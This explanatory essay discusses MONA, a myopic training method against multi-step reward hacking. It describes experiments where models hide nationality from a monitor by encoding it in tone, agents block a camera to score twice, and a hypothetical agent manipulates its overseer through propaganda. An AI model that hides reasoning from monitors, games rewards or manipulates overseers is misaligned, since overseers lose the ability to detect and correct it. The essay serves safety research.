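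One experiment suggests that the monitor did not teach the model to hide its reasoning. The researchers had accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

They also checked whether the hack took two steps by having a frozen model make the decisions from the learner's summaries. Early in training, the frozen model did almost as well as the learner, so biased summaries alone were enough. Later, the learner became better than the frozen model at reading its own summaries, which means the two steps had become coordinated.

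Both tasks test short-sighted optimisation more than far-sighted approval. In the loan task, the monitor barely penalised the MONA learner's summaries, so the first step provided little training signal, and most of the improvement probably came from the second. In the programming task, the grader checked whether the tests were correct and looked no further ahead. Neither task shows how well an overseer can guide a long plan. A fourth experiment, in which two agents bid against each other at auctions, was inconclusive because agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning never settled on the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent.

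### A camera in a grid world

Camera Dropbox, the third setting, allows longer plans. An agent on a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes has 50 steps to push one into a hole. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent should score once. But if the agent first blocks the camera with one of the boxes, it can push both in and score twice.

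Farquhar and colleagues made the approval far-sighted by computing the best policy for the intended reward and using that policy's value function as the approval. The intended reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for any further one. The one-step learner pushed in a single box, while learners with long horizons blocked the camera.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) gives figures for a version with neural networks, taken from data that came with the original code. Ordinary reinforcement learning ended with 91.5% reward hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, compared with no hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour for MONA. Heath did not repeat the full training, so this confirms the published contrast but is not an independent replication.

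With perfect approval, the result is close to what the algebra for h = 1 predicts, because the approval already contains the value of each state under the intended reward. In the general form of MONA, a learner with a longer horizon adds up several rewards and then the approval, which acts as a terminal value. Farquhar and colleagues also ran tests with random noise added to the approval, and these are more informative. With more noise, the one-step learner failed at the task more often, and success required a longer horizon. Even with a lot of noise, at least one horizon length gave good performance without hacking.

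Choosing that horizon would be difficult in practice, because it depends on how many steps the hack takes, and a designer who doesn't know which hacks exist can't count their steps. When the researchers changed the boxes so that blocking the camera required two or three of them, longer horizons became safe. Lengthening the horizon also doesn't always improve performance. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small task in which a one-step agent earns 91, the highest possible return, and a two-step agent earns −91.

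Another test started with an agent that always hacked. MONA trained it to stop in about as many steps as it took to train a new agent. The method can therefore remove a hack that an agent has already learned, as well as keep an agent from discovering one.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

An overseer could make the job easier by waiting to see what happens before giving approval. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications. A frozen model made a decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The learner again conveyed nationality through tone, because that influenced the frozen model's decisions. This approval passes the value of the hack back to the step that prepares it, as in the last row of the table for the fork.

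The paper describes a range of options for the overseer, from pure prediction to observed outcomes. The most cautious overseer asks whether an action would help him if he had to finish the task himself, which rules out any plan he could not carry out. In the main experiments, he judges how useful the action looks, assuming that the agent will continue. He might also consult a more capable forecaster, such as a prediction market, but then it matters what the forecaster is predicting. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high reward, without mentioning that the designer would object. At the other end of the range, an overseer who plays out every episode and credits each action with the final result has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

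An agent that relies on the overseer's foresight also misses good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, its 37th move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved of it. Losing such moves has no benefit in Go, because winning is exactly what the designers want. Farquhar and colleagues recommend MONA for tasks where designers trust neither the reward nor their own ability to judge the agent's steps. In 2025 they thought it was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and preferred better monitoring for those.

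### The case against myopic training

Richard Ngo questioned the value of such training in a 2020 critique that Farquhar and colleagues cite. He argues that to approve of the right actions, an overseer has to predict their outcomes and judge how good those would be. A useful approval signal is therefore a value function, and it reflects the flaws in the overseer's judgement of outcomes.

He supports this with an identity. Let M(s, a) be the whole signal that the one-step learner receives, and give a far-sighted learner the reward

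R'(s, a, s') = M(s, a) − γ max over a' of M(s', a')

The Q-function of the learner trained on R' is then M, so it behaves identically to the learner trained one step at a time on M. Ngo thinks that an overseer who can supply M could also supply something very close to R', and that the short horizon does not itself add safety.

At the fork, M is 0 for walking to the control room and 100 for tampering once there. R' for walking there is therefore 0 − 0.9 × 100 = −90, the same penalty as in the equivalent long-horizon reward for a one-step planner. The identity is correct, but to write down R', a designer needs to know the highest score available in every state the agent might enter, including states she has never thought about. With a one-step horizon, the learner behaves as if she had included the penalty of 90, although the designer knows nothing about the faulty device. Defenders of myopic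 training add that a far-sighted learner with R' would have to work out long-term consequences that the overseer had already worked out.

They also claim that small errors in approval do less damage than small errors in rewards. A far-sighted learner can find a state with a mistaken reward and steer towards it from far away. A one-step learner does so only if the overseer approves of each step, and someone watching the bicycle would probably not have approved when it turned back. Ngo replies that approvals are not independent. An overseer who wrongly expects a very good outcome will approve of every step that leads there, just as the one who valued the dead end at 20 would approve of every step on the road to it.

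Ngo's other objection is that training on approval demands more of the overseer. Training a Go program with ordinary reinforcement learning requires knowing only who won, but training it on approval requires understanding the merits of each move. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the overseer can take time during training and even commission research on a single action, and that judging a plan is easier than devising one. Some defenders also expect overseers to use AI assistance to stay ahead of the agent they are training. If they can't, the agent will be less capable than one trained on outcomes.

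The hardest case for MONA is an agent that manipulates its overseer through his predictions of what it will do. Ngo imagines an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book. If he imagines it in enough detail, the propaganda may persuade him, and he approves the paragraph. If he can't imagine that much detail, he also can't reward good plans that depend on details. An overseer of rocket building, for example, would have to know months in advance which bolts the rocket needs.

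The disagreement is therefore about whether useful plans need forecasts as detailed as those that would let a manipulative plan succeed. In the programming task they did not, since a grader who ignored coverage was still good enough to train a better programmer. But that plan had only two steps, and building a rocket would take more foresight. There is less disagreement about observed outcomes. Ngo agrees that an overseer who waits to see what happens gives the agent more opportunity to manipulate him, and a hack returned in this way in the loan experiment with the frozen model.

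Short-sighted training also does not necessarily produce short-sighted thinking. The overseer cares about long-term consequences, so an agent can earn approval by working them out, and it might use the same ability to pursue its own goals. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes only the incentive for multi-step hacks that comes from reinforcement learning, and that a model may still pursue hacks for other reasons.

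### When the approval is itself learned

In Camera Dropbox, the original approval came from an exact calculation using the intended reward, which no real overseer could perform. Heath replaced it with two classifiers trained on recorded behaviour. One estimates the probability that an action belongs to intended behaviour, and the other estimates the probability that it belongs to a hack. The agent's reward is the difference between the two probabilities.

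In the best run with learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and tried most settings only once. He points out that an agent has no opportunity to hack if it fails at everything, so the absence of hacking may reflect poor training rather than good oversight. Longer training could lead to either competence or hacking. The second classifier also needs examples that someone has labelled as hacks, but MONA is meant for situations where nobody can identify them.
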